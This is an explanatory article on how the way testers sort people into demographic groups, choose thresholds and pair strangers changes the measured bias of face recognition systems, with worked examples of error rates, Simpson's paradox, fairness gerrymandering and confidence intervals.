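# How the choice of demographic groups changes measured bias in face recognition

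## Error rates, thresholds and groups in face recognition

Face recognition is the automatic comparison of photographs of faces to find out whether they show the same person. Phones use it to unlock for their owner, border gates use it to check travellers against their passports, and police forces use it to identify people caught on camera. All such systems make mistakes, and many make them more often with some demographic groups than with others. "Bias" in face recognition usually means this difference in error rates.

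The size of that difference depends on which error the tester counts, how strict a match threshold the operator has set, and how the tester has sorted people into groups. Sorting by race and age together gives a different figure from sorting by race alone, and it can change which group appears worst served.

### From two faces to a decision

*Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3* (Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka, 2019), a study of 189 algorithms at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), describes the steps in face recognition. A detector finds the face in each photograph. A neural network then turns the face into a feature vector, a list of numbers that carries information about identity. The network usually has not been trained on photographs of that person and has no built-in representation of any individual. The system compares the vectors from two photographs and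 produces a similarity score, which is higher when the faces are more alike. It counts the pair as a match if the score is at or above a threshold.

A comparison is mated if both photographs show the same person and non-mated if they show two different people. Mated scores should be high and non-mated scores low, but in practice the two ranges overlap, so some errors remain whatever threshold the operator sets. Raising the threshold reduces false matches between different people but increases failures to match photographs of the same person.

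Nearly all operators use one threshold for everybody. If photographs of two different elderly women tend to score a little higher than photographs of two different young men, that threshold will let through more false matches among the elderly women. Grother and colleagues point out that a difference in scores matters only when it pushes some of them across the threshold. They also fault most academic studies for comparing groups at equal false match rates instead of at one shared threshold, because this hides the difference in false matches that would appear in real use.

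Systems use these comparisons in two ways. In verification, or one-to-one comparison, a person claims an identity and the system compares the person's face with one stored photograph. In identification, or one-to-many search, the system compares an unknown face (the probe) with every face in a database and returns a list of candidates. The list holds either a fixed number of the closest faces or only those whose scores reach the threshold.

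Guessing a person's sex or age from a photograph is a different task from face recognition. The software takes one image, doesn't compare it with a second face, and picks from answers that the developer fixed in advance. People have often confused the two tasks. Grother and colleagues note that two studies of software that guesses sex, which did badly on Black women, became standard evidence about face recognition although neither tested it. The international standard for measuring group differences, ISO/IEC's *Information technology — Biometric performance testing and reporting — Part 10* (2024), excludes age and gender estimation.

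### Four error rates

Four rates describe how often a system is wrong, or right, at a given threshold. The counts in this example are invented.

| Rate | What it measures | Example |
|---|---|---|
| False non-match rate (FNMR) | Share of mated comparisons that score below the threshold | 20 of 1,000 = 2% |
| False match rate (FMR) | Share of non-mated comparisons that score at or above it | 5 of 50,000 = 0.01% |
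| True positive identification rate (TPIR) | Share of searches for a person who is in the database that return that person | 190 of 200 = 95% |
| False positive identification rate (FPIR) | Share of searches for a person who is absent that still return a candidate above the threshold | 6 of 200 = 3% |

FPIR counts searches rather than candidates, so a search that returns ten wrong faces adds no more to it than a search that returns one. It tends to be far higher than FMR because a single search involves many comparisons. If a system compares the probe with each of N people in turn, and each comparison has the same independent chance of a false match, then FPIR = 1 − (1 − FMR)^N. With 10,000 people in the database, an FMR of 0.003% gives an FPIR of about 26%. Some search algorithms do not work this way, and their FPIR has to be measured in a separate test of searches, according to NIST's *FRTE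 Demographics*, the agency's running summary of its results.

The National Physical Laboratory's *Facial Recognition Technologies* (2025), a British test of police search software against about 180,000 reference images, shows how much the threshold matters. At a threshold of 0.90, the software found 91.9% of the people who were in the reference images and gave no false positives. At 0.80 it found 99.0%, with an FPIR of 2.7%. At 0.70 it found 99.8%, but 32.6% of searches for people not in the reference images returned a match. A tester comparing FPIR at 0.90 would find no difference between groups, however they grouped the subjects, because there were no false positives at that threshold.

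FMR also depends on how the tester pairs people, because every non-mated comparison involves two people. Random pairs mostly differ in sex, age or country of origin, which makes them easy to tell apart. Grother and colleagues tested one algorithm on application photographs of people born in 24 countries. For each country, FMR rose more than tenfold when they moved from random pairs to pairs of the same sex, age group and country. They regard random pairing as unsuitable for testing face recognition, since a sensible impostor would use the papers of someone of the same age and sex.

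### Who bears the error

On a phone, a false non-match makes the owner try again, while a false match lets a stranger unlock it. Both errors harm the owner. Phones are in effect less secure for people from a group with a high FMR.

At a border gate, a false non-match delays a genuine traveller, who may have to try again or see an officer. A false match admits a person carrying someone else's passport, which benefits that person and harms the border authority and perhaps the passport's rightful holder.

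If a police search misses a person who is in the database, investigators lose a lead and the person they are looking for benefits. The National Physical Laboratory points out that a false positive affects someone whose picture was already in the database and who may now become a suspect. It does not directly affect the unknown person in the probe photograph. Testers still usually report the false positive identification rate (FPIR) by the group of the person in the probe. This is a reasonable but imperfect guide to which group carries the risk, because most, but not all, of the candidates a search returns belong to the same group as that person.

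Some police forces apply no threshold and instead request a fixed number of the closest faces, such as 50. Every search for someone who is not in the database then returns candidates, so FPIR is 100% for every group and the measured difference between groups is zero by construction. Grother and colleagues observe that what matters then is how well human reviewers judge the candidates.

### Sorting people into groups

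A partition sorts all the people in a test into groups that do not overlap. In *Fairness Index Measures to Evaluate Bias in Biometric Recognition*, Kotwal and Marcel (2023) state the condition that each sample belongs to exactly one of K groups, so the group sizes N₁, N₂, …, N_K add up to the total N. They concede that real data may not meet this condition, because the list of categories is finite and people often assign them subjectively. In the British test, for example, 24 of the 401 volunteers came under "Mixed and Other", and the results by ethnicity cover only Asian, Black and White subjects.

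Granularity is how finely a partition divides people. A partition into three ethnic groups is coarse, while one that combines ethnicity, sex and age is fine. When a tester crosses several attributes, each resulting group is called a cell. NIST crosses five regions of birth with five age groups and two sexes, which gives 50 cells. Each cell is an intersectional group, meaning a group defined by two or more attributes together, such as Black women aged 21 to 29.

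The attributes in common use are race or ethnicity, sex or gender, age, country of birth and skin tone. None of them comes with its groups ready-made:

- **Race or ethnicity.** Category lists vary from one dataset to the next. Kotwal and Marcel (2025), in *Review of Demographic Fairness in Face Recognition*, describe one widely used set, RFW, that separates African, Asian, Caucasian and Indian faces, and another, DiveFace, that puts Indian and African subjects into a single group.
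- **Sex or gender.** Most tests use two groups. Some rely on what people say of themselves and others on official records.
- **Age.** Age is continuous, so the tester has to cut it somewhere. Grother and colleagues cut at 20, 35, 50 and 65, while the National Physical Laboratory used the bands 12–20, 21–29, 30–41 and 42–76. A 32-year-old shares a group with 22-year-olds in the American study and with 40-year-olds in the British one.
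- **Country of birth.** This often stands in for race where records hold no race label. Grother and colleagues kept to countries with little long-distance immigration to make the substitution safer, and they also treat country of birth as meaningful in itself for travel.
- **Skin tone.** The Fitzpatrick scale, which dermatologists devised, has six types, the Monk scale has ten tones and the older von Luschan scale has 36.

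### Summarising a gap

The gap is the difference or ratio between the error rates of two groups, or of the worst and best groups when there are more than two. In an invented example, four groups have these false match rates per 10,000 comparisons: younger women 12, older women 2, younger men 6 and older men 9. Four summaries are in regular use. In their formulas, x is a group's rate, n is the number of groups and x̄ is the arithmetic mean of the rates.

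| Summary | Formula | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Difference | x_max − x_min | 12 − 2 = 10 per 10,000 |
| Worst-to-best ratio | x_max / x_min | 12 / 2 = 6 |
| Worst over geometric mean | x_max / (x₁ · x₂ · … · x_n)^(1/n) | 12 / (12 · 2 · 6 · 9)^(1/4) = 12 / 6 = 2 |
| Gini coefficient | n/(n − 1) · Σᵢ Σⱼ \|xᵢ − xⱼ\| / (2n²x̄) | 4/3 · 66/232 = 0.38 |

The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, adds up the differences in error rate between all pairs of groups. It is 0 when all rates are equal. The factor n/(n − 1), where n is the number of groups, makes it reach 1 when a single group has all the errors. Without that factor, the maximum would be 0.5 for two groups and 0.75 for four, so dividing people into more groups could increase the measured inequality for that reason alone.

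The difference and the ratio can rank the same two gaps in opposite order. In ISO/IEC's examples, an FNMR of 10% in one group and 20% in another is a gap of 10 percentage points or a factor of 2, while an FMR of 1% in one group and 3% in another is a gap of 2 points or a factor of 3. Counting failures instead of successes also changes the ratio. If one group has a TPIR of 98.5% and another 97%, their success rates are nearly identical, but the system misses people in the second group twice as often.

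Both measures look only at the extremes. Elobaid, Ramoly and colleagues (2024), in *Sum of Group Error Differences*, object that a system which fails one group can then receive the same mark as a system which fails several. Variations on the example bear them out, and they show that the other two summaries have an oddity of their own:

| Rates in the four groups | Difference | Worst-to-best ratio | Worst over geometric mean | Gini |
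|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, 12 | 10 | 6 | 3.83 | 0.56 |
| 2, 6, 9, 12 | 10 | 6 | 2.00 | 0.38 |
| 2, 12, 12, 12 | 10 | 6 | 1.57 | 0.26 |

When more groups have the worst error rate, the difference and the ratio do not change, while the geometric-mean measure and the Gini coefficient improve because the worst rate becomes normal. Vemury and Howard (2022) remark in *Fairness, Demographic Differentials, and ISO 19795-10 Updates* that, in the extreme case, a system that declares every pair of faces a match is perfectly fair. A gap between groups is therefore hard to interpret without the underlying error rates.

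Error rates of zero cause a more practical problem. If the older women in the example had no false matches, the worst-to-best ratio and the geometric-mean measure would both require division by zero. Vemury and Howard recommend the Gini coefficient partly because it can still be calculated in this case. Zeros are most likely in small groups, so a tester who divides people more finely is more likely to get them.

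Reports should also state which partition a published ratio uses. NIST's summary page gives a worst-to-best ratio for FMR across its 50 cells and another for FNMR across regions of birth only. Anyone using the two ratios to learn which error is more unequally spread would be comparing a fine partition with a coarse one.

### Three kinds of reversal

A reversal is a change of partition that flips the direction of a gap, changes which group is worst off, or changes the verdict on fairness. The four invented cells can produce all three kinds. Suppose each cell contributes the same number of comparisons, both people in every comparison come from the same cell, and the test is large enough to ignore chance. A merged group's rate is then the average of its cells' rates.

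| Partition | False matches per 10,000 | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | women 7, men 7.5 | 1.07 |
| Age | younger 9, older 5.5 | 1.64 |
| Sex by age | younger women 12, older women 2, younger men 6, older men 9 | 6 |

When people are grouped by sex alone, men have slightly more false matches than women, but among younger people, women have twice as many as men.

The group that fares worst depends on how the tester sorts people. Men fare worse than women when the tester sorts by sex alone, but younger women fare worst when the tester sorts by both sex and age.

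The choice of groups can change whether a system is accepted. If a buyer requires a worst-to-best ratio of 2 or less, this system passes by sex and by age but fails badly by sex and age together. ISO/IEC's standard leaves regulators and purchasers to decide how large a gap is acceptable. If they set a limit without specifying the groups to compare, the tester can choose a grouping under which the system passes.

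## Why regrouping the same results can change the answer

Arithmetic limits how much regrouping can change the measured gap between the worst and best groups, and the limits depend on what the error rate counts. An FNMR or an FPIR counts events that each belong to one person, such as a traveller failing to match their own passport or a search with someone's photograph returning a stranger. Splitting groups more finely can widen the gap in these rates or leave it unchanged, but cannot narrow it. An FMR counts pairs of people, who may come from different groups, so a finer split can make a gap disappear.

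### Rates that belong to one person

Suppose a tester splits women into younger and older women. Every comparison of a woman with herself falls into one of the two subgroups. The FNMR for all women is therefore the average of the two subgroup rates, weighted by each subgroup's share of the comparisons. In general, if subgroup i has rate xᵢ and makes up a share wᵢ of its group, the group's rate is X = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where the shares add up to 1. The proof then takes two lines:

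1. An average cannot lie outside the values it averages, so every group contains a subgroup with a rate of at least X and a subgroup with a rate of at most X.
2. The worst subgroup is therefore at least as bad as the worst group, and the best subgroup at least as good as the best group, so neither the difference nor the ratio between worst and best can shrink.

For example, suppose the failure rate is 4% for women and 3% for men, so the ratio of the highest rate to the lowest is 1.33. If the women's 4% is the average of 6% for younger women and 2% for older women, and the men's rate is 3% at every age, splitting the results by age as well raises the ratio to 3. This wider gap is between younger and older women, not between the sexes. The same argument applies to FPIR, provided every search runs against the same database.

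The proof holds for any rates the test recorded, including differences due to chance. Splitting a sample into more and more groups will therefore tend to widen the measured gap even when the software is equally accurate for everyone.

It applies only when the new partition divides the old groups into smaller ones. Replacing groups based on sex with groups based on age does not do that, and neither does moving an age boundary from 35 to 30. In those cases the gap can grow or shrink.

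The proof also doesn't extend to the Gini coefficient or to the worst rate divided by the geometric mean. Both fall, indicating less bias, as more groups share the worst rate. Suppose two groups have error rates of 2% and 12%, and the second is split into halves with rates of 12% each. The Gini coefficient falls from 0.71 to 0.38, and the worst rate divided by the geometric mean falls from 2.4 to 1.8, although nobody's chance of an error has changed. A buyer who sets a limit on the Gini coefficient gives the seller a reason to subdivide groups with high error rates.

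### A gap that flips when the groups merge

Weighted averages can also reverse the direction of a gap. In this invented test of 1,000 women and 1,000 men, each person makes one attempt to match their own photograph:

| False non-matches | Younger | Older | All ages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 10 of 200 = 5% | 16 of 800 = 2% | 26 of 1,000 = 2.6% |
| Men | 32 of 800 = 4% | 2 of 200 = 1% | 34 of 1,000 = 3.4% |

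The software fails more often with women than with men among both the young and the old, yet less often with women overall. This reversal, known as Simpson's paradox, arises because the software fails more often with young people, and most of the men in the test are young while most of the women are old.

At a given age, being a woman adds 1 percentage point to the failure rate. For either sex, being young adds 3 points. Young people make up 80% of the men and 20% of the women, and this 60-point difference raises men's overall failure rate by 0.6 × 3 = 1.8 points relative to women's. Men's overall rate is therefore 1.8 − 1 = 0.8 points higher than women's, even though women fail more often at any given age. This reversal occurs whenever the share of young people is more than about 33 percentage points higher among men than among women. It could not occur if both sexes had the same age mix,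 because the overall difference would then be an average of the differences within each age band.

Both answers are correct, but they answer different questions. A border authority whose travellers have exactly this mix of ages will see its gates reject more men than women. Comparing the sexes within each age band, or giving both the same mix of ages, shows whether the software handles a woman's face worse than that of a man of the same age. If each sex is half young and half old, women fail 3.5% of the time and men 2.5%. The overall figures are least useful when the age mix comes from recruitment, for instance because a test drew its men from a university and its women from a retirement club, since the figures then depend on who volunteered as much as on the software.

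ISO/IEC's *A study of the differential impact of demographic factors* (2021), a technical report, advises testers to look for such hidden variables before they begin. For example, a difference between men and women in a biometric test might really be a difference between tall and short people. In one of the studies it summarises, *Face recognition performance: Role of demographic information*, researchers selected 102,942 of about a million police photographs and grouped them by age, sex and race so that, when one attribute varied, the other two stayed roughly constant. Women, Black people and people aged 18 to 30 still had the lowest rates of correct matches with FMR set at 0.1%.

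Holding age constant may not be enough, because the women and men in each age band may still differ in some other attribute, which need not be demographic. In another study in ISO/IEC's report, 363 people tried 11 camera systems. Men's mated scores were higher than women's on average when the software compared the new photographs with ones from earlier years, but the difference disappeared when it compared them with photographs from the same day. A tester who mixed the two kinds of comparison would have reported a moderate sex gap that was accurate for neither kind.

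### Equal by race and equal by sex, but not by both

A tester can rule out Simpson's paradox by recruiting the same number of people for each combination of race and sex, but separate results by race and by sex can still hide a large difference between those combinations. Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2017) give the extreme case in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*. Half of a population is Black and half is White, half of each race is female, and a classifier gives a favourable label only to Black men and White women. Half of each race and half of each sex then get the label, but within each combination, either everyone gets it or no one does. The researchers named this fairness gerrymandering, after the drawing of electoral districts to favour one party, and they stress that it can happen by accident.

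A milder version with false non-match rates and cells of equal size looks like this:

| FNMR | Women | Men | Both sexes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 5% | 1% | 3% |
| White | 1% | 5% | 3% |
| Both races | 3% | 3% | 3% |

The four rates are a (Black women), b (Black men), c (White women) and d (White men). Equality by race means a + b = c + d, and equality by sex means a + c = b + d. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives b − c = c − b, so b = c and a = d. If both equations hold, the rates must follow the diagonal pattern in the table, but the two diagonals can still be far apart. With an average of 3%, a could be anything from 0% to 6%. A system that fails 3% of people in every cell would have the same results by race and by sex as one that fails 6% of Black women and White men and nobody else.

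An exact balance like this would be unlikely in a real face recognition system, because sex would have to affect errors in opposite directions among Black and White people, and by the same amount. A partial balance is much more likely. Kearns and colleagues found similar violations when they applied standard machine learning methods to real data, and *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) cites later experiments in which common methods for making classifiers fair often equalised results on single attributes but left large differences between crossed groups. These experiments give reason not to assume that equality by race and by sex extends to crossed groups, but they concerned classifiers in general and don't show how often face recognition fails in this way. Regrouping does produce a reversal in the National Physical Laboratory's results for British police software.

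An obvious remedy would be to demand equal error rates in every subgroup anyone can define. Kearns and colleagues point out that no imperfect system could pass, because one can always define a group after the event as the people whom the system got wrong. They instead fix a family of groups in advance, built from the protected attributes, and discount the small ones. A system passes if, for every group in the family,

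α · β ≤ γ,

where α is the group's share of the population, β is the distance between the group's rate and the overall rate, and γ is the tolerance. (For false positives, α counts only the people for whom a positive result would be wrong.)

In the table above, each cell holds a quarter of the people and lies 2 points from the average, so the product is 0.25 × 0.02 = 0.005. A group that makes up 1% of the population, with a failure rate 30 points above the average, scores 0.01 × 0.30 = 0.003. At a tolerance of 0.004, the small group would pass and the cells in the table would fail. The rule is statistically sound, because testers cannot reliably estimate rates in tiny groups. It is harder to accept as a definition of fairness, because testers are often looking for a small, badly served minority.

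The number of possible groups also grows quickly as a tester adds attributes, and Kearns and colleagues prove that searching some large families of groups for a fairness violation is computationally hard in the worst case. This matters little for face recognition tests with three or four attributes, because a tester can list every combination. The number of people available limits these tests long before computing time does.

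### Rates that belong to a pair

False matches do not follow the weighted-average rule for people, because each one involves two people. Suppose a tester draws two people at random from a large group, and let wᵢ be subgroup i's share of that group. The chance that the first comes from subgroup i and the second from subgroup j is wᵢwⱼ. The group's false match rate is therefore

FMR = Σᵢ wᵢ² · FMRᵢᵢ + Σᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢwⱼ · FMRᵢⱼ,

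where FMRᵢᵢ is the rate for pairs within subgroup i and FMRᵢⱼ the rate for pairs with one person from i and one from j.

Take a group with two equal subgroups. Pairs within either subgroup match falsely at a rate of 0.001, and mixed pairs at 0.0001, because people from different subgroups look less alike. The formula gives ¼ × 0.001 + ¼ × 0.001 + ½ × 0.0001 = 0.00055, which is lower than the rate within either subgroup. Now compare this mixed group with a uniform group in which any two people match falsely at a rate of 0.001:

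| Partition | Mixed group | Uniform group | Worst-to-best ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coarse | 0.00055 | 0.001 | 1.8 |
| Fine | 0.001 and 0.001 | 0.001 | 1 |

The coarse partition shows a gap that the fine one does not. This does not contradict the earlier proof. The coarse rate is still an average, but half of the pairs in it are mixed pairs, which drop out of the results under the finer partition because they belong to neither subgroup.

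The more subgroups a category contains, the safer it appears. With k equal subgroups, a rate f within each and a rate g between them, the formula reduces to f/k + (1 − 1/k)g. For f = 0.001 and g = 0.0001:

| Number of equal subgroups | FMR of the whole category |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.001 |
| 2 | 0.00055 |
| 5 | 0.00028 |
| 10 | 0.00019 |

The chance of a false match between two people of the same subgroup is the same in the first and last rows, but the category's FMR is less than a fifth as high in the last row. A label such as "Asian" can cover people with origins in India, China and Japan, so its FMR may make the software look better than the FMR for a label that covers people who look more alike.

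The pair formula can also change which group appears worst off. If the rate within each of two subgroups is 0.0015 instead of 0.001, the mixed group's overall rate is 0.0008. That is lower than the uniform group's 0.001, even though the rate within each subgroup is higher.

### How much alike strangers score

These results depend on false matches being rarer between subgroups than within them. If every pair of strangers had the same chance of a false match, the formula would give that rate for any grouping. The size of the effect has to be measured.

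*The Effect of Broad and Specific Demographic Homogeneity* (Howard, Sirotin and Vemury, 2019) measured how false matches vary with the demographics two people share. It used one commercial algorithm at a fixed threshold to compare non-mated pairs, meaning faces of two different people, from the 2018 Biometric Technology Rally, a US Department of Homeland Security test of commercial equipment. Broad homogeneity is the rise in false matches when the two people share an age group, sex and race, whichever these are. Specific homogeneity is the difference in false matches between one such group and another, such as older White men and older Black men.

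The broad effect was far larger, with FMR more than 400 times higher for matched pairs than for pairs from heterogeneous groups, according to ISO/IEC's account. Among the matched groups, the highest rate (older White men) was less than three times the lowest (older Black men). How the tester pairs people can therefore affect FMR much more than which group they belong to. If a tester used matched pairs for one group and random pairs for another, the pairing alone could create a gap many times larger than any real difference between the groups.

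The factor of 400 cannot be used directly as the ratio of f to g in the pair formula, because it compares people who share all three attributes with people from mixed groups. Two people from a single racial category already share one of those attributes, so the drop between its subgroups should be smaller. Still, the tenfold drop in the invented example looks modest next to a factor of 400.

Results from one algorithm are weak evidence of a general property. A follow-up study, *Quantifying the Extent to Which Race and Gender Features Determine Identity* (Howard, Sirotin and colleagues, 2020), tested five commercial face algorithms on 333 volunteers, with an iris recognition algorithm as a control. It compared 3,324 new face photographs with 1,205 older ones of the same people. For each volunteer, it then took the 99th percentile of the scores against other volunteers, which is the score that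 only 1% of those comparisons exceeded. For all five face algorithms, this score was higher against people of the same gender and race than against people who differed in both. The iris algorithm showed no such effect.

The follow-up provides stronger evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size. It reports scores instead of false match rates, and the 99th percentile is well below the rare, very high scores that cause false matches at a strict threshold. The comparisons by race cover only Black and White volunteers because the sample had too few people of other races.

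Howard and colleagues also broke each algorithm's scores down into 333 independent patterns of variation and found that, on average, 14 followed gender and race to a statistically significant degree. Even in those patterns, people of the same gender and race differed from one another. Across all the patterns, clustering by gender and race accounted for an average of 10% of the variation in scores, ranging from 6% to 14% depending on the algorithm. Removing the patterns linked to gender and race brought scores for demographically similar and dissimilar strangers closer together, but it also made it harder to tell whether two images showed the same person. In Howard, Sirotin and colleagues' slides, *Quantifying Race and Gender Effects in Face versus Iris Algorithms* (2020), the best algorithm after the removal still made that distinction better than any of the others had before it. The pair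 effect therefore comes from how developers currently build face recognition, and it might shrink.

*Face Recognition* (Robinson, Livitz and colleagues, 2020) adds support from a different dataset. The researchers assembled 20,000 photographs of 800 people, with 100 people in each of eight cells defined by ethnic group (Asian, Black, Indian or White) and sex. They used one openly available network to compare every face with all the others. The cells are rough, because the researchers relied partly on software to assign people to ethnic groups. Even so, when the closest face belonged to the wrong person, that person nearly always came from the same cell.

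### Choosing the strangers

A tester who reports FMR therefore has to decide which strangers to compare as well as how to group them. NIST now uses pairs of the same sex, age group and region of birth, which removes most of the mixed pairs from the calculation. Elobaid and colleagues object that measures based only on such pairs don't reflect real use, where an impostor may look nothing like the victim. Which pairs are relevant depends on who the impostor is likely to be. Matched pairs suit a border gate, where an impostor can choose whose passport to use. Anyone could pick up a phone left on a train, so the relevant pairs in that case are closer to random.

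In a police search, the strangers are the people in the database. NIST's *Relating 1:1 and 1:N False Positive Rates* (2022) adapts the pair formula to this case. If the database holds nⱼ people from group j, the false positive identification rate for searches with a photograph of someone from group i is approximately

FPIRᵢ = Σⱼ FMRᵢⱼ · nⱼ,

as long as the false match rates are low. Suppose men match other men falsely at a rate of one in a million, women match other women at the same rate, and a man and a woman match at one in ten million. In a database of 9,000 men and 1,000 women, the formula gives an FPIR of 0.91% for men and 0.19% for women. That is nearly a fivefold gap, from software with identical FMRs for men and women. With 5,000 of each, both rates would be 0.55%.

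Howard and colleagues raise the same concern about a most-wanted list made up mostly of men, where men who are not on the list run a higher risk of misidentification because they have male faces. Some search algorithms adjust their scores so that FPIR does not grow with the size of the database, and NIST notes that this also reduces the differences between groups. For other algorithms, a gap in FPIR depends on the database as well as the software. A police force that wants to know its own gap has to test on a database with a similar mix of people to the one it searches.

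## Groups made from initials: how much difference arises by chance

Alsayed (2026), in *When Fairness Metrics Disagree*, sorted the people in Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public set of face photographs, by the first letter of their names. A widely used face recognition network then did better with some letters than with others:

| Names beginning with | Reported accuracy | FMR | FNMR | Accuracy these error rates allow |
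|---|---|---|---|---|
| A–F | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.95–0.97 |
| G–L | 0.88 | 0.06 | 0.04 | 0.94–0.96 |
| M–R | 0.85 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.92–0.95 |
| S–Z | 0.83 | 0.10 | 0.06 | 0.90–0.94 |

Some initials may be more common in one sex or language than in another, but four blocks of the alphabet should be nearly interchangeable. The study therefore suggests how large a difference a tester can measure between groups that are essentially alike. Alsayed's own aim was different, to study whether different fairness measures agree. The dataset has no demographic labels, so Alsayed used initials in their place and treated the falling accuracy as a real disparity.

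The study is a weak placebo test. Alsayed leaves confidence intervals to future work and does not state how many comparisons each group contains. The reported accuracies are also inconsistent with the error rates. Accuracy is the share of all decisions that are correct, so it must lie between 1 − FMR and 1 − FNMR, whatever the mix of mated and non-mated pairs. All four reported values are below that range. The paper also reports an FNMR gap between groups of close to 1 when the threshold is high, which would mean the software rejected nearly every mated pair in one block of the alphabet and almost none in another.

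Alsayed's main conclusion, that fairness measures contradict one another, is based on a "disagreement index". The index compares measures two at a time and averages the differences between their rescaled values and between the ranks they give the groups. Zero means full agreement, and Alsayed reports values from 0.99 to 1.14. Yet all three measures in the table put the groups in the same order, with A–F best and S–Z worst. The index may be high only because a high accuracy is good and a high error rate is bad. If the groups are ranked from highest to lowest on every measure, A–F comes first on accuracy and last on both error rates, and the table's figures give an index of 0.91. Ranking the groups from best to worst instead lowers the index to 0.24. Most of the remaining disagreement comes from the rescaled values, because A–F still scores 1 on accuracy and 0 on both error rates. Reversing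 the accuracy scale too would lower the index to 0.02. The formula does not reverse that scale, and Alsayed does not say whether the groups were ranked from highest to lowest or from best to worst.

### The gap to expect from chance

Suppose 1,200 people each try once to match their own photograph, and the true FNMR is 5% for everyone. A tester divides them at random into four groups of 300. Each group should have 15 failures, but one may have 11 and another 19. The standard error measures how far a group's rate typically falls from the true rate p when the group has n people:

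SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.05 × 0.95/300) = 1.26 percentage points.

The gap between the worst and best groups is usually larger than this, because it compares the two extremes. If the groups are the same size and their rates roughly follow a bell curve, the expected gap is the standard error times a constant that depends only on the number of groups.

| Groups | People in each | Standard error (points) | Constant | Expected gap (points) |
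|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 600 | 0.89 | 1.13 | 1.0 |
| 4 | 300 | 1.26 | 2.06 | 2.6 |
| 12 | 100 | 2.18 | 3.26 | 7.1 |

Dividing people into more groups widens the gap that arises by chance, because each group's rate becomes less certain and there are more groups that could land at an extreme. With twelve groups, the worst typically has about nine failures and the best about two, a ratio of more than 4, even though the software treats everyone alike.

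The same calculation gives a rough check on Alsayed's result. Chance would produce a 7-point accuracy gap, on average, if each block of letters held only about 100 independent comparisons. With 1,000 in each, chance would produce a gap of about 2 points, and a mistake in the calculations or a difference between the photographs would be a more likely explanation for the 7-point gap.

To measure how large a gap arises by chance when groups differ in size, a tester can keep each person's results the same, shuffle the group labels at random, calculate the gap, and repeat this thousands of times. If only 1% of the shuffles produce a gap as large as the real one, chance is an unlikely explanation. This repeats the initials experiment with thousands of random groupings instead of one. *meval* (Sutariya and Petersen, 2025), a statistical toolbox for testing medical imaging software, uses a version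 that divides each difference by its standard error, which keeps the test reliable when results vary more in one group than in another.

Chance distorts ratios more than differences. Schuckers, Fatima and colleagues (2023), in *Statistical Methods for Testing Equity of False Non Match Rates*, simulated tests of a system with an FNMR of 2.5% and ten attempts per person. They measured how far the rate of any group could move when they resampled the people in the test, and took the level that 95% of resamples stayed below:

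| People in the test | Groups | Largest change in points | Largest change as a ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 3 | 1.8 | 2.7 |
| 400 | 6 | 3.0 | 290 |
| 1,200 | 3 | 1.0 | 1.6 |
| 1,200 | 6 | 1.6 | 2.5 |

Ratios become unstable when a group is likely to have only a few errors. More accurate software makes this worse because it produces fewer errors.

### Confidence intervals and groups with no errors

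A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that would capture the true rate in 95% of repeated tests. The simplest method takes the measured rate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors. It works badly when there are few errors, and the interval can include negative error rates. The Wilson interval, which Sutariya and Petersen use for rates of this kind, avoids the problem. It contains every possible true rate p that lies within 1.96 standard errors of the measured rate, with the standard error calculated from p rather than from the measured rate.

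| Failures | Simple interval | Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1 of 100 | −1.0% to 3.0% | 0.2% to 5.4% |
| 5 of 100 | 0.7% to 9.3% | 2.2% to 11.2% |
| 15 of 300 | 2.5% to 7.5% | 3.1% to 8.1% |

If a group has no failures, the simple interval shrinks to exactly 0%, which wrongly implies that the true rate must be zero. The rule of three gives a better upper limit of roughly 3/n for a group of n people. If the true rate p were higher than that, the chance of seeing no failures, (1 − p)ⁿ, would be below 5%. A group of 50 people without a failure could therefore have a true rate of up to about 6%.

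Schuckers, Fatima and their colleagues use this rule to avoid dividing by zero. In their simulations, a group with no errors gets a rate of 1.5/n, the midpoint between 0 and 3/n. This substitute rate depends entirely on the size of the group. A group of 50 with no errors would get a rate of 3%, and would appear to have three times the error rate of a group of 500 with five errors.

### Counting people instead of photographs

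These formulas assume that every attempt is independent, but attempts by the same person are not. Someone whose reference photograph is poor may fail all ten attempts, and the tester learns little more from those ten failures than from the first.

Schuckers, Purnapatra and colleagues (2022), in *Statistical Methods for Assessing Differences in False Non-Match Rates Across Demographic Groups*, give a formula that allows for this. If n people make m attempts each, the variance of the measured FNMR (the square of its standard error) is

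p(1 − p)/(nm) × (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where ρ is the correlation between two attempts by the same person. It is 0 if the attempts are unrelated and 1 if a person always succeeds or always fails. With 100 people, ten attempts each and ρ = 0.2, the last factor is 2.8, so the 1,000 attempts carry as much information as 357 independent ones. More attempts soon stop helping. At that correlation, 100 people can never be worth more than 100/0.2 = 500 independent attempts, however often they try. In simulations with correlations from 0.05 to 0.45, the number of people in each group affected the margin of error more than anything else did.

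The uncertainty in false match rates is also harder to estimate because each person appears in many pairs. A hundred people form 4,950 non-mated pairs, and one person with an easily confused face can produce false matches in many of their 99 pairs. *Beyond ROC-AUC* (2026), a paper on reporting biometric accuracy, resamples pairs instead of people and acknowledges that this may make its intervals too narrow.

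Resampling here means the bootstrap. The tester draws people at random from the test, putting each one back before the next draw, until the new sample is as large as the original, so some people can appear more than once and others not at all. The tester repeats this many times, recalculating the error rate for each sample, and the spread of the results estimates the uncertainty. *Contamination at the Operating Point* (2026), a study of face recognition benchmarks, draws 2,000 samples of people and also recalculates the threshold in each, because a threshold chosen to give a particular FMR is itself an estimate.

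The ordinary bootstrap can inflate the false match rate (FMR). If one person enters a resample twice, the two copies can be miscounted as different people with identical faces. In a resample of 1,000 people, about one pair in 1,000 would consist of such copies. Counting those pairs as non-mated would add 0.1 percentage points to the FMR, which is ten times a true rate of 0.01%. In *Assessing Performance and Fairness Metrics in Face Recognition* (2022), cited in *Confidence Intervals for Error Rates in 1:1 Matching Tasks* (2023), Conti and Clémençon argue that the plain bootstrap is invalid for rates calculated over pairs. They recentre the resampled rates to remove the shift, which makes the procedure harder to carry out and explain.

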